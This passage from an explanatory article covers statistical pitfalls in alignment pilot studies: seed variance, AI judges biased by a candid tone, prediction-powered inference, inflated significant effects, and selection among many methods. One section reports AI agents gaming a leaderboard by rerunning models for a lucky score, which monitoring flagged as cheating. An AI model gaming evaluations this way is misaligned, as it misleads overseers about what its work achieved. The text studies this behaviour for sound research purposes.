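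Pairing recovers some of the lost precision. If a scenario is difficult for both models, subtracting one model's result from the other's largely cancels that difficulty, so the differences may be less correlated within scenarios than the raw results. But if the training fixes some scenarios completely and leaves others untouched, the differences within each scenario will be strongly correlated, and the results from 10 scenarios will still carry only about as much information as 10 independent observations.

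Repeated answers raise the same problem. Suppose the team asks the original model each of the 50 prompts ten times, giving 500 answers. If about half the variation in its results comes from differences between prompts, the standard error of its failure rate falls from 6.5 to about 4.8 points. Treating the 500 answers as independent would wrongly give 2.0 points. More answers give a better estimate of how the model behaves on these 50 prompts, but they don't make the prompts more representative of others. Anthropic recommends averaging the answers to each question into one score, which avoids treating them as independent.

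### One trained model is one observation of a training method

Fine-tuning is also partly random. The *training seed* sets things like the order of the training examples and the starting values of any newly added weights. Two runs with the same data and settings but different seeds produce different models, and one may be more honest than the other. Because the example pilot had one training run, its p-value applies only to the claim that this fine-tuned model deceives less than the original. The write-up will probably make the broader claim that honesty fine-tuning reduces deception.

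*Memory or a Clock?* (2026), a study of AI agents that navigate grid-world maps, separates the sources of variation in a way that carries over to language models. With prompts in place of maps, a method's average score over $S$ seeds, $n$ prompts and $k$ answers per prompt has the variance

$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{seed}}}{S} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{prompt}}}{n} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{seed}\times\text{prompt}}}{S\,n} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{answer}}}{S\,n\,k}$$

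if the sources are independent. The seed-by-prompt term is there because one trained model may find certain prompts easier than another trained model does. More prompts shrink every term except $\sigma^2_{\text{seed}}/S$. With one training run, $S$ is 1 and that term stays at its full size however many prompts the team adds.

Suppose that failure rates differ between seeds with a standard deviation of 5 points (an illustrative figure). Testing one fine-tuned model on 1,000 independent prompts would measure that model's failure rate to within about 1 point, but the standard error for the method's average failure rate would still be about 5.1 points. Training six models and testing each on a different sixth of the prompts would reduce that standard error to about 2.3 points. In the example pilot, including this variation between seeds widens the unpaired interval to roughly 0 to 36 points,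 which just includes zero.

The 5 points are an assumption because a single run can't show how much runs differ. Two studies measured this variation for related kinds of fine-tuning. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) varied only the seed while training models on ordinary data that can weaken their safety behaviour. In the most extreme case, a Llama model with about a billion parameters scored either 0.73 or 0.82 for harmfulness, depending on the seed. Fine-tuning increased harmfulness substantially in every case, so the seed changed only the size of the effect. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) repeated one recipe for training a model to reason in a language with little training data. The variation between runs was about twice the sampling error that researchers usually quote, and larger than some of the differences between recipes that the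 project had been reporting. Neither study tested an alignment intervention, so they show that seed variation can be large enough to matter, but not how large it is for honesty training.

Few alignment studies measure it, mainly because retraining is expensive:

- *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) uses a single trained model for most of its results, since testing one model on more cases costs little compared with training another. It repeats only the final fine-tuning stage, for one kind of model.
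- *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) fine-tuned eight models on thirteen datasets to study emergent misalignment. It acknowledges that its error estimates leave out much of the variation between training runs, because repeating all 104 combinations would have taken far more computing power.
- *SHARD* (2026), which presents a method for making models both safe and helpful, kept one trained model fixed and had it answer 50 prompts five times each. The results differed by only a few points, but as the paper acknowledges, this check can't replace retraining with several seeds.

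*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) retrained with several seeds and calculated its error bars from the variation between them, which is the right basis for a claim about a method. However, misaligned behaviour appeared earlier in some runs than in others, which was visible in the plots of individual runs but not in the averages. A low misalignment score at the end of a run could mean that the intervention had worked, or just that the run had ended before the problem appeared.

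Two or three seeds are better than one, but too few for a sign test to reach significance. *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (2026), a study of errors in the notes that AI agents write for themselves, points out that a sign test on three seeds can't give a two-sided p-value below 0.25, even if all three agree. The lowest possible value falls to 0.031 with six seeds, the fewest that can get below 0.05, and to 0.016 with seven. Three seeds are also too few to measure the variation between seeds. In that study, there was almost no variation across three seeds, but plenty in a later sample of 44.

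Whether a pilot needs several training seeds depends on how the team will use the result. If it will deploy the exact fine-tuned model it tested, other seeds are irrelevant and the p-value applies to the model being deployed. If it plans to recommend the method, or to retrain next month on newer data, the seed is the unit of analysis. A system prompt has no training seed, but its exact wording is a similar source of variation. Results can also vary across base models. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, susceptibility to emergent misalignment differed widely among the eight models, with no clear relation to size, so a pilot on one base model has a sample of one at that level.

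### When the judge's errors change with the intervention

AI judges make two kinds of mistake. A judge can miss a deceptive answer, and it can wrongly flag an honest one. If $q$ is the true deception rate, the rate that the judge reports is

$$r = q\,(1-\text{miss rate}) + (1-q)\,(\text{false-flag rate})$$

If the judge's miss rate and false-flag rate are each the same in both arms, its errors make a real effect look smaller and harder to detect, but they don't create an effect where none exists. With a miss rate of 20% and a false-flag rate of 10%, the reported difference is 70% of the true one, so a true fall of 18 percentage points would appear as about 13.

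The dangerous case is a judge whose error rates depend on the arm. Suppose the honesty training didn't reduce deception, and the true rate is 20% in both arms, but the training made the model sound more candid and apologetic. The judge still wrongly flags 10% of honest answers, but the new tone fools it, and its miss rate rises from 20% to 60%:

| Arm | Deceptive answers caught | Honest answers flagged | Reported rate |
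|---|---|---|---|
| Without the intervention | 20% × 0.8 = 16% | 80% × 0.1 = 8% | 24% |
| With the intervention | 20% × 0.4 = 8% | 80% × 0.1 = 8% | 16% |

The judge's scores show an 8-point improvement that did not happen. The p-value for this difference would typically be about 0.3 with 50 prompts per arm and about 0.002 with 500. A larger study makes the false finding look more convincing because extra prompts reduce sampling error but not the judge's bias.

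Statisticians have a standard repair for known error rates, the Rogan-Gladen correction, which solves the equation above for $q$:

$$q = \frac{r - \text{false-flag rate}}{1 - \text{miss rate} - \text{false-flag rate}}$$

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) discusses this approach, in which people label a small *calibration set* of answers that the judge has also scored. In the example, the corrected rate is 0.14/0.7 = 20% without the intervention and 0.06/0.3 = 20% with it, so the false improvement disappears. This works only if the team measures the judge's error rates separately in each arm. If the team measured them only on the original model's answers and applied them to both arms, the corrected rate for the fine-tuned model would be 0.06/0.7, or about 9%, and the false improvement would grow from 8 to 11 points.

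### Judges that agree closely with humans

Many teams check their judge by having people label a sample and reporting how often the judge and the people agree, beyond what chance would produce. A common measure is Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. On the original model's answers, the judge in the example would have a kappa of about 0.65, which researchers conventionally call "substantial agreement". On the fine-tuned model's answers, kappa would be about 0.32, and a team that validated the judge before training would not have seen this drop.

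Arawjo simulated biased judges in studies where the conditions did not differ, to test how well high agreement protects against false positives. For scores on a five-point scale, the false positive rate was highest when agreement was around 0.80 to 0.90, which researchers usually call almost perfect. The rate fell to the intended 5% only when agreement was above 0.99. For yes-or-no labels like those in the example pilot, higher kappa reduced the false positive rate, but it could still be about 37% at a kappa of 0.81.

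A judge that agrees with people more often can also produce more false positives. Random error makes a judge disagree with people, but it also hides any small bias in favour of one arm. With less random error, the same bias is easier to detect and produces a low p-value. Agreement scores mostly reflect the random error. The problem arises only when the judge's bias differs between conditions, since Arawjo's unbiased simulated judges gave false positives at the normal rate. His advice never to run tests on raw judge scores is therefore stricter than some judges require. But a team can't tell from an agreement score which kind of judge it has, and alignment interventions often change a model's tone, so the advice is sound for pilots like this one.

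He also shows the problem with real data. Six AI judges scored 860 essays by students learning English. He chose the four essay topics because trained human raters gave them almost the same average scores. The averaged AI scores had a kappa of 0.66 with the human ratings. A test on the AI scores found a difference between topics with p = 0.0002, while the human ratings of all 860 essays gave p = 0.47.

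### Correcting the judge with human labels

*Prediction-powered inference* (PPI) corrects a judge without requiring anyone to work out its error rates. Arawjo credits it to Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues, who introduced it in 2023. The team takes the judge's average over all answers in an arm, then adds the average gap between human and judge on a random subset that people have labelled:

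$$\hat{q} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{all}} \text{judge}_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{labelled}} \left(\text{human}_i - \text{judge}_i\right)$$

Suppose a larger version of the constructed study has 1,000 answers per arm, of which people label 100. The judge's average is about 24% in the arm without the intervention and about 16% in the arm with it. On the labeled answers, the human average is about 4 points lower than the judge's in the first arm and about 4 points higher in the second, so both corrected estimates are about 20%.

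Subtracting the bias and then running an ordinary test on all 2,000 adjusted scores would give the same estimates as PPI, but the interval would be much too narrow because the test ignores the uncertainty in the bias, which is estimated from only 100 human labels per arm. PPI includes that uncertainty. The standard error of the difference is about 1.8 points on the raw judge scores, which makes an 8-point improvement look beyond doubt, but about 5 points after the PPI correction. The human labels alone would have given a standard error of 5.7 points.

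So the 1,800 unlabelled answers improved the precision only a little. How much a judge helps depends on its squared correlation with the human labels, $\rho^2$. Arawjo gives the number of human labels to which the combined data are equivalent as

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1-\rho^2\left(1-\frac{n}{N}\right)}$$

$\rho^2$ is about 0.43 for the original model's answers, which makes the 100 labels worth about 163, but only about 0.11 for the fine-tuned model's answers, which makes them worth 111. These figures assume a refinement of PPI that gives less weight to a poor judge. Arawjo suggests aiming for a $\rho^2$ of at least 0.4 and not using a judge below 0.2, so this judge is just good enough for the original model's answers but falls below the cutoff for the fine-tuned model's.

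PPI requires the team to choose the labelled answers at random from every arm, and to label the same prompts in each arm if it wants a paired analysis. The team can't reuse answers that helped it tune the judge's instructions, because the judge would then look more accurate than it is. Arawjo recommends at least 30 human labels per arm and treats 15 as the minimum. The human labels also have to be accurate, which is a serious concern when measuring deception, because a candid tone may fool people as well as the judge.

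For the example pilot, it's easier to have a person read all 100 answers without knowing which model wrote which, which would take a few hours. If people labelled 30 of the 50 answers in an arm and $\rho^2$ were 0.43, PPI would make those labels as informative as about 36 labels, whereas labelling the other 20 answers would give 50. Careful labelling matters at this size because correcting one missed lie in the fine-tuned arm, making the totals 15 and 7, would raise Fisher's p-value from 0.048 to about 0.09.

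### Choosing a different judge

Even if the judge isn't biased towards one arm, a different judge would have given different scores. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, measured this effect using three AI judges and 141 responses to prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance of the average safety score. Disagreement between judges about particular responses accounted for another 16.7%, and the wording of the judge's instructions for less than 0.5%. In this study and another on political ideology, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than those that included these sources of variance, so including them made the errors roughly two to three times as large.

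Messing also shows that intervals which omit this variation contain the true value less often as the number of items grows. This is also why the false improvement looked more convincing with 500 prompts than with 50. He projects that using three judges and three versions of the instructions on the safety benchmark would cut the standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost.

These figures apply to the score of a single set of answers, but a pilot measures the difference between two arms, so they don't justify simply doubling or tripling the pilot's standard error. If a judge is equally strict with both arms, its strictness shifts both scores and largely cancels out of the difference. The part of the judges' disagreement that depends on the arm remains, and Messing did not measure it. The 43.8% is also a rough estimate because it comes from only three judges, although the judge-related share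 stayed between 68% and 83% when he dropped any one of them.

His method addresses how consistent the scores are, but judges can be consistently wrong. Several judges from different companies may all give higher scores to the same apologetic tone, and averaging their scores would then produce a stable but biased estimate. Arawjo's six essay judges came from six providers, and averaging their scores did not remove the false difference between topics. Running a second or third judge is cheap and will expose some problems, but only comparison with careful human labels in both arms can reveal a bias that the judges share.

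## Why do significant effects from small pilots tend to shrink?

Even if the judge is fair to both models, the 50 prompts are unrelated, and the team deploys the exact model it tested, the example pilot's estimate of 18 points is probably too high. People notice the result because it was significant, and only a large estimate can be significant in a study this small.

### What the threshold does to a 5-point effect

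In a constructed case, honesty training lowers the true deception rate from 30% to 25%, and each arm has 50 prompts. The formula used for the example pilot gives a standard error of about 8.9 points for the difference.

An estimate has to be at least 1.96 × 8.9, or about 17.5 points, from zero to be significant, so one close to the true effect of 5 points cannot be significant.

If 1,000 teams ran this pilot, their estimates would average 5 points, the true effect, but only about 87 would be significant. About 81 of those would show deception falling by 17.5 points or more, and about 6 would show it rising by at least that much. If only these 87 were written up, readers would see effects with an average size of about 21 points, more than four times the true effect. When one of those teams repeated its pilot, the expected result would be 5 points, because the repeat wasn't selected for being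 significant, and the effect would seem to have shrunk even though the model and the training were the same.

Andrew Gelman and John Carlin named these two errors in their 2014 paper "Beyond Power Calculations". A *Type M* (magnitude) error is a significant estimate of the wrong size. Its expected value is the *exaggeration ratio*, the average size of significant estimates divided by the size of the true effect:

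$$\text{exaggeration ratio} = \frac{E\left(|\hat{d}|\ \text{given}\ |\hat{d}| > 1.96\,SE\right)}{|d|}$$

Here $d$ is the true difference, $\hat{d}$ is the estimate, and the ratio is about 4.3. A *Type S* (sign) error is a significant estimate in the wrong direction. Of the 87 pilots, 6 had this error, so the Type S rate is about 7%.

Both errors depend only on how large the true effect is compared with the standard error. With 50 prompts per arm and a starting rate of 30%, the normal approximation gives:

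| True drop | Power | Average size of significant estimates | Exaggeration ratio | Wrong sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 9% | 21 points | 4.3 | 7% |
| 9 points | 18% | 22 points | 2.4 | 1% |
| 18 points | 62% | 23 points | 1.3 | almost none |

(With Fisher's test, the power is lower and the exaggeration somewhat worse.)

The third column barely changes. In a pilot of this size, a significant estimate will be a drop of around 22 points whether the true drop is 5 or 18, so its size depends more on the number of prompts than on the intervention.

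### Exaggeration in real studies

Nobody can calculate the exaggeration ratio directly in a real study, because nobody knows the true effect. To get around this, van Zwet, Schwab and Senn (2020), in *The statistical properties of RCTs and a proposal for shrinkage*, collected the estimate and standard error for one main outcome from each of 23,747 trials in the Cochrane database of medical reviews. Each trial's estimate divided by its standard error equals the true effect divided by the standard error, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. Because they knew the amount of noise, they could subtract it from the overall spread and recover the distribution of true effect-to-standard-error ratios, though not the true ratio for any single trial.

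The median trial had only 13% power. Most trials aim for 80% or 90% power to detect a benefit worth having, but many treatments turn out to do less than that, so van Zwet and colleagues don't think the low power means that researchers planned their sample sizes badly. Alignment interventions may well also have smaller effects than their pilots were designed to detect.

A trial with 13% power that reaches significance overstates its effect by a factor of 2.9 on average. The factor is 6.3 at 7% power, 1.55 at 41% and 1.09 at 85%. For a trial of unknown power whose result is only just significant, the median factor is about 1.7. This median is lower than 2.9 partly because trials with more power produce more of the significant results. The example pilot was only just significant, so if alignment pilots resemble medical trials, a more realistic guess for its effect is 18 points divided by 1.7,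 or about 11 points.

Replications show a similar fall in effect size. In the Open Science Collaboration's 2015 psychology project, discussed earlier, the average effect, measured as a correlation, fell from about 0.40 in the original studies to about 0.20 in the replications. Selection on significance alone would halve the effects if the original studies had about 25% power. Flexible analysis and differences between the original studies and the replications may also have contributed.

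### Large effects need few prompts

The problem almost disappears when the true effect is very large. Suppose the original model deceives on 45 of 50 prompts and the fine-tuned model on 5 of 50. The drop is 80 points, with a standard error of 6 and a simple 95% interval from 68 to 92. If the true effect is anywhere near that size, practically every pilot reaches significance, so the threshold filters out almost nothing and the exaggeration ratio is almost exactly 1. Even ten prompts per arm would be enough, because 9 failures out of 10 against 1 out of 10 gives a p-value of about 0.001 on Fisher's test.

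Having only 50 prompts is therefore not much of a problem by itself if the standard error is small compared with the effect. Some alignment pilots can easily meet this condition, especially when the team has chosen prompts on which the original model nearly always fails. But while a large effect is less likely to be due to sampling error, it could still be due to a biased judge.

### Shrinking the estimate on purpose

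Van Zwet and colleagues propose correcting the exaggeration by *shrinkage*, which means moving the estimate towards zero by an amount that depends on how noisy the study is. In the simplest version, the true effects of similar interventions follow a bell curve centred on zero with standard deviation $V$, and the corrected estimate is

$$\hat{d}_{\text{shrunk}} = \hat{d} \times \frac{V^2}{V^2 + SE^2}$$

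For the example pilot, with a standard error of 7.9 points and $V$ set to 10 points, this reduces the estimate from 18 points to about 11. The same estimate from a larger study would shrink less.

Van Zwet's team replaces the single bell curve with a mixture of four, fitted to the Cochrane trials. One of the four is very wide, so an estimate many standard errors from zero barely shrinks. Applying the mixture to the example pilot gives an estimate of about 12 points. By the same calculation, the ordinary 95% interval would contain the true value only about 90% of the time among results this far from zero.

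The method assumes that the estimate is unbiased and roughly normal, which van Zwet and colleagues consider reasonable with at least about 60 observations. It also treats benefits and harms as equally common. The hardest assumption to defend is that the new study resembles those used to estimate the curve. Van Zwet and colleagues expect that frequentists may refuse to treat the trial as one of thousands of unrelated trials, and that Bayesians may want to include prior knowledge about the particular treatment. They offer the method as a supplement to other analyses.

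This assumption is a serious weakness for alignment research. There is no collection of 20,000 alignment pilots, so a team that uses the Cochrane curve is assuming that the effect of honesty training is about as large, relative to the noise, as that of a typical medical treatment.

A bad prior can make the estimate much worse. If a sceptical team sets $V$ to 3 points, its estimate for the example pilot becomes 2.3 points. If the true drop is 18, estimates shrunk this much will typically be wrong by about 16 points, twice the error of the raw estimates. With $V$ at 10 points, the typical error is 8.5 points if the true drop is 18, only slightly worse than without shrinkage. If the true drop is 5, the same prior cuts the typical error from about 9 points to 5. An optimistic team that sets $V$ to 30 points gets an estimate of 17, which is almost no correction. A moderate prior is the safest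 choice when a team knows little, because it adds little error if the effect is large and removes a lot if the effect is small.

The better solution is to learn the prior from a team's own past experiments. Schultzberg and Frånberg (2026), who work on Spotify's experimentation platform, discuss this for product tests in *Bayesian Inference Procedures for A/B Testing*. Their preferred prior has a lump of probability at exactly zero, for changes that do nothing, and a bell curve for the rest. They say that learning it requires 200 or more past experiments from the same programme. They also warn that even a large collection can give a poorly calibrated prior, for example if it contains only successful experiments or mixes programmes with different typical effects.

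Published alignment papers mostly report interventions that worked, so the typical effect in a collection of their results would probably look too large, and a correction based on it would be too weak. The papers also cover very different interventions, from one-line prompts to full retraining.

Another remedy, which needs no prior, is to report every pilot regardless of its p-value. In the constructed case, the raw estimates averaged 5 points across all 1,000 teams, and selecting only the significant ones introduced the bias. A lab that records all its pilots can check its own average and will eventually have the data for a good prior. An outside reader usually sees only the pilot that someone chose to publish, so they have more reason to shrink the estimate.

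### Choosing outcomes, cut-offs and prompts afterwards

A significance threshold is only one kind of filter. Suppose the team in the example pilot also measures flattery, hedging, unnecessary refusals and rule-breaking, which makes five outcomes with deception. If the training affects none of them and the results are unrelated, the chance that at least one is significant is $1 - 0.95^5$, or about 23%. With 20 outcomes it is 64%. A write-up that mentions only the significant outcome will exaggerate its effect for the same reason as before. (Outcomes scored from the same answers are usually related, which lowers these chances.)

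Scoring cut-offs create the same opportunity. An AI judge might rate deception from 1 to 10, and the team has to decide which ratings count as deceptive. It could defend a cut-off of 4, 5 or 6, and each would give slightly different totals. A shift from 15 and 6 to 14 and 7 would be enough to make the result nonsignificant. A team that looks at all three cut-offs and keeps the most favourable one will, on average, report a larger effect than a team that chose its cut-off beforehand. The team may do this honestly, because it can easily mistake the cut-off that gives a clear result for the one that measures deception best.

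Dropping prompts can matter even more. In the paired version of the example pilot, the fine-tuned model improved on 11 prompts and got worse on 2. If someone rereads those two prompts after seeing the results, decides they are ambiguous and removes them, the totals become 15 of 48 and 4 of 48. The drop grows from 18 to 23 points, and Fisher's p-value falls from 0.048 to 0.009. The two prompts may be ambiguous, but nobody checked the 11 prompts that improved for the same problem.

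The choice of method can inflate an effect the most, because trying another prompt or training recipe is easy. Suppose a team tests ten system prompts that have no effect, each on its own 50 test prompts, and the true deception rate is 30%. The best of the ten will show a rate of about 20% on average. The best of 150 useless methods will show about 14%, close to the 12% that the fine-tuned model showed in the example pilot. Testing every method on the same prompts reduces this inflation, since a hard set of prompts is hard for all of them, but does not eliminate it.

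### The best of about 150 methods

In the automated-researcher study, a large real example of choosing among methods, Chen and colleagues had agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 work on one alignment failure at a time. Five agents shared a leaderboard and proposed, trained and scored methods for up to 48 hours or until their scores stopped improving. They produced 44 to 221 methods per failure. The best method closed 26% of the gap to a perfect score for sycophancy (agreeing with users instead of telling them the truth), 82% for deception and 96% for reward hacking (exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored).

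Chen's team acknowledges that taking the best of roughly 150 noisy scores biases the result upwards. The bias is probably modest here. With about 200 test examples, the standard error of a benchmark score is at most 3.5 points. If all 150 methods were equally good, the top one would score about 9 points above the average on one benchmark by chance, and combining three to five benchmarks per failure, as the study does, should reduce the effect of luck. Luck therefore can't explain most of an 82% improvement, though it can easily determine which of several good methods ranks first.

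Some agents tried to exploit random variation in scores. Monitoring flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods as cheating, and in 26 of those cases an agent had rerun the same model hoping for a higher score. One agent called this "a lottery on a fixed-quality model". One lucky rerun of a method that already worked well reached the top three on its leaderboard.

To test whether the improvements were real, the researchers held out one benchmark for each failure and never showed it to the agents. The top method on the leaderboard beat the untrained model on the held-out benchmark for all ten failures. If each comparison had been a coin toss, ten wins out of ten would happen about once in 1,000 tries. This is good evidence that the methods have benefits beyond the scores the agents were trying to improve.

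For the next two tests, the researchers instead took the leading methods for each failure and picked the one with the highest held-out score. The first test applied the chosen methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and the gains persisted. The second used Petri, an automated audit in which one AI model questions another over several turns. There, the methods made the models safer for almost every failure and conversation length. The audit is the better check on whether selection inflated the gains, because the researchers had not used its scores to choose the methods. The larger models were new, but their scores came from the same held-out benchmarks that the researchers had used in picking the methods.

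The audit also suggests that most of the search's benefit came from reaching the middle of the leaderboard. On deception, where Petri scores run from 1 to 10 and lower is safer, the untrained model scored 7.5. A method near the middle of the leaderboard scored 5.4 and the winner 5.7, each with a margin of error of about 0.6. On prompt injection (following instructions hidden in the material the model is reading), the untrained model scored 8.7, the middle method 2.5 and the winner 2.1. Chen and colleagues audited only four methods for each failure, which they consider too few to tell whether the benefit levels off.

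A different kind of selection caused a much larger drop. In one experiment, a team of agents worked on prompt injection with only one benchmark to improve, and its best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. On two other prompt-injection benchmarks, the method closed 2.0% and −11.9% of the gap, where the negative figure means the model got worse. A larger sample from the original benchmark would not have revealed the problem, because the gain was real but specific to that benchmark.

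A larger version of the experiment, on jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals), gave much the same result. Three teams each worked on a different benchmark, and together they trained and scored 453 methods. Each team improved on its own benchmark, but on benchmarks it hadn't seen, the average change for its winning method was within 0.03 of zero on a scale from 0 to 1. A team needs prompts of a different kind to find out whether it has fitted its method to the test, because fresh prompts of the same kind can correct only for luck.

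Selection also complicates the comparison with humans. For seven of the failures, 28 experienced researchers submitted 30 ideas, with up to eight hours for each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. However, the agents' score was the highest of about 150 attempts, while no failure had more than seven human ideas. The agents could also see what had worked and try again, whereas the humans received no scores. Chen and colleagues rightly decline to treat this as a direct comparison. The result shows that a cheap search can produce strong candidates, which would benefit anyone using such a system, but not that an agent's typical idea is better than a researcher's.

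### A striking result that nobody predicted

Researchers can also select among hypotheses by running an experiment and reporting its most striking pattern. Fukui (2026) argues in *Alignment as Iatrogenesis* that safety instructions can cause "alignment backfire", making groups of AI agents behave worse in some languages. In each simulation, ten agents talked with one another as the scenario became more coercive. Fukui gave none, some or all of them a system prompt telling them to refuse harmful requests and protect vulnerable people, then measured the outcome with a "collective pathology" score based on keywords and other markers in the conversation.

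In English, giving the prompt to all ten agents lowered the score sharply compared with giving it to none (Hedges' g = −1.84, where g is the difference between the averages in standard deviations). In Japanese, it raised the score (g = 0.77, p = 0.038).

The abstract describes all four of the paper's studies as preregistered, meaning that the researcher publicly recorded the hypotheses and analysis in advance. But according to the methods section, the first study, which produced the reversal, was exploratory and not preregistered. An earlier pilot with two runs per condition had suggested four hypotheses. The main experiment confirmed none of them, and the reversal was unexpected. A surprising result is a good reason to run another study, but the p-value of 0.038 is hard to interpret because nobody knows how many other surprising patterns would have received the same attention.

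With 15 runs in each condition, the 95% interval for the Japanese effect runs from 0.06 to 1.92, or from negligible to very large. The reported averages and standard deviations do give a g of 0.77, and a conventional formula puts the interval at about 0.03 to 1.51, which also barely excludes zero. The English interval, from the same number of runs, is −3.24 to −1.06, far from zero. The English effect is large enough to distinguish clearly from zero in a sample this small, but the Japanese effect is not.

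A later preregistered study tested a remedy, telling the agents to address one another by name. It did not reduce the pathology score as predicted. For one unfavourable comparison in Japanese, the paper gives a g of +0.765 with a 95% interval from −1.781 to −0.069. A positive estimate can't have an interval that lies entirely below zero. The two most likely come from subtracting the conditions in opposite orders, in which case the interval should run from 0.069 to 1.781. The slip is probably harmless, but it appears in one of the results that the paper presents as evidence that the remedy did harm.

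The study of 16 languages provides stronger evidence, and it supported both of its main preregistered hypotheses, but one of its tests is circular. Fukui sorted the languages into eight where the prompt had raised the pathology score and eight where it had lowered it, then reported that the change in score differed between the groups with p < 0.001. Sorting by the sign of the change guarantees that the groups differ on it, so the same test would have given a significant result on pure noise.

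Fukui then added runs in which three, five or seven of the ten agents received the prompt. The prompt still lowered the score across the languages where it had seemed to help. Across the languages where it had seemed to backfire, the effect was close to zero and not significant, although Dutch, Italian and French individually still showed substantial increases. For most of those languages, then, the evidence better supports the conclusion that the prompt doesn't help than the conclusion that it does harm. In the final study, the benefit in English appeared in all three model families tested, while the backfire in Japanese depended on the model.

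## When is an effect large enough to matter?

Even if honesty training really does lower the deception rate by the 18 percentage points estimated in the example pilot, the team still has to decide whether that reduction is worth having. That depends on how much harm a deceptive answer does, what the training costs and what else the team could do, none of which the pilot measured. The same result can also look impressive or modest depending on how a write-up expresses it.

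### Five ways to express the same nine answers

| Measure | Example pilot | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in failure rates | 18 points | 2 to 33 points |
| Relative reduction | 60% | 5% to 83% |
| Odds ratio | 3.1 | 1.1 to 8.9 |
| Cohen's h | 0.45 | 0.06 to 0.84 |
| Prompts per deceptive answer avoided | 5 to 6 | 3 to 50 |

The difference in percentage points leaves out the starting rate. A fall from 30% to 12% and a fall from 18% to 0% are both 18 points, but only the second eliminates the problem.

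The relative reduction doesn't show how common the problem was. Drops from 30% to 12% and from 0.5% to 0.2% are both 60% reductions, but the first prevents 180 deceptive answers per 1,000 prompts and the second prevents 3. The relative figure also depends on which outcome the team counts. Deceptive answers fell by 60%, from 15 to 6, while answers that weren't deceptive rose by only 26%, from 35 to 44.

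The *odds ratio* avoids that last problem. It divides the odds of deception in one arm by the odds in the other:

$$\frac{15/35}{6/44} \approx 3.1$$

Counting the opposite outcome only inverts the odds ratio. But readers tend to take an odds ratio of 3.1 to mean that the original model was about three times as likely to deceive, when it was 2.5 times as likely. The difference between the two ratios is larger when failures are common. If one model fails 90% of the time and another 75%, the odds ratio is 3, though the first fails only 1.2 times as often.

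*Cohen's h*, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen popularised, transforms both rates before subtracting them:

$$h = 2\arcsin\sqrt{0.30} - 2\arcsin\sqrt{0.12} \approx 0.45$$

The transformation stretches differences near 0% and 100%, so a given h is about equally easy to detect whatever the starting rate. This is useful for planning sample sizes, but h doesn't show what the rates are. A fall from 50% to 28% has an h of 0.45, and so does a fall from 5% to 0%.

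"One deceptive answer avoided per 5 to 6 prompts" is the easiest version to picture. It is 1 divided by 0.18, and it depends as much on the prompts as on the training. If the original model deceives on 0.3% of ordinary prompts and the training removes 60% of those failures, it prevents one deceptive answer in about 560 prompts.

### Why "medium" doesn't settle the matter

Cohen suggested calling an h of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. By that scale, the example pilot found a nearly medium effect, but the interval runs from well below small to just above large.

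Even a precise estimate would not make it informative to call an effect "small" or "large". Funder and Ozer (2019) argue in *Evaluating Effect Size in Psychological Research* that these labels are meaningless without a stated comparison or purpose. They report that Cohen later told friends he regretted suggesting them.

The label also depends on the measure. Expressed as a correlation, the example pilot's effect is r = 0.22. That is between small (0.10) and medium (0.30) on Cohen's scale for correlations, but slightly above medium (0.20) on Funder and Ozer's. Their scale partly reflects what psychologists usually find, since the average published effect in social psychology is about 0.21. *The Meaningfulness of Effect Sizes in Psychological Research* argues that effects differ too much between subfields and study designs for any general scale to work, and recommends reporting them in their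 original units. General scales have the same problem with alignment pilots, because a team can make large effects possible by choosing prompts on which the original model often fails.

Some researchers square the correlation and say that the intervention "explains 5% of the variance", which makes almost anything sound trivial. Funder and Ozer illustrate the problem with a game in which a player tosses a nickel and a dime and wins the value of each coin that lands heads. The dime explains 80% of the variance in winnings and the nickel 20%, which suggests that the dime matters four times as much. The dime is worth only twice as much, and the unsquared correlations (0.89 and 0.45) match that 2:1 ratio.

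Comparisons with familiar effects are more helpful. Funder and Ozer give a correlation of 0.14 between taking drugs like ibuprofen and getting pain relief, and 0.11 between taking antihistamines and having less of a runny nose. People take these drugs anyway, because they are cheap and the symptoms are unpleasant.

### Setting a smallest effect of interest

The *smallest effect of interest* is the smallest effect that would justify acting. *Bayesian inference for psychology. Part I* gives an example from hotels. Guests reuse their towels around 6% more when a sign tells them that most other guests do. That increase matters to a hotel if the savings on laundry exceed the cost of changing the signs.

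For honesty training, the calculation needs a few more terms. The training has to beat the best cheaper alternative by enough to pay for its own costs:

$$d_{\min} = d_{\text{alt}} + \frac{\ell\,u + c}{v}$$

Here $d_{\text{alt}}$ is the drop in deception that the alternative would give, $\ell$ is the share of prompts on which the training makes the answer less helpful, $u$ is the harm from one such answer, $c$ is the training cost per prompt, and $v$ is the harm from one deceptive answer.

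To continue the constructed example, suppose a one-line honesty prompt would lower deception by 6 points with almost no drawbacks. The training makes 8% of answers needlessly evasive, and the team considers a deceptive answer twice as bad as an evasive one. The cost of training is negligible when spread over all future prompts. The smallest effect of interest is then 6 + 8/2 = 10 points.

The harm per failure is a value judgement that can change the threshold a lot. If the deceptive answers concerned medicine doses and were 20 times as bad as evasive ones, the threshold would be 6.4 points, or 0.4 points without the honesty prompt as an alternative. Team members who disagree about the harm can at least see how far apart their thresholds are.

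The harms and benefits must also be measured over the same mix of prompts. The example pilot used only prompts that put the model under pressure. If these make up 1% of real traffic but the evasiveness affects all of it, the training prevents about 2 deceptive answers per 1,000 prompts and makes 80 others evasive. A deceptive answer would then have to be about 44 times as bad as an evasive one for the training's benefit to equal its harm, even if the honesty prompt were not available as an alternative.

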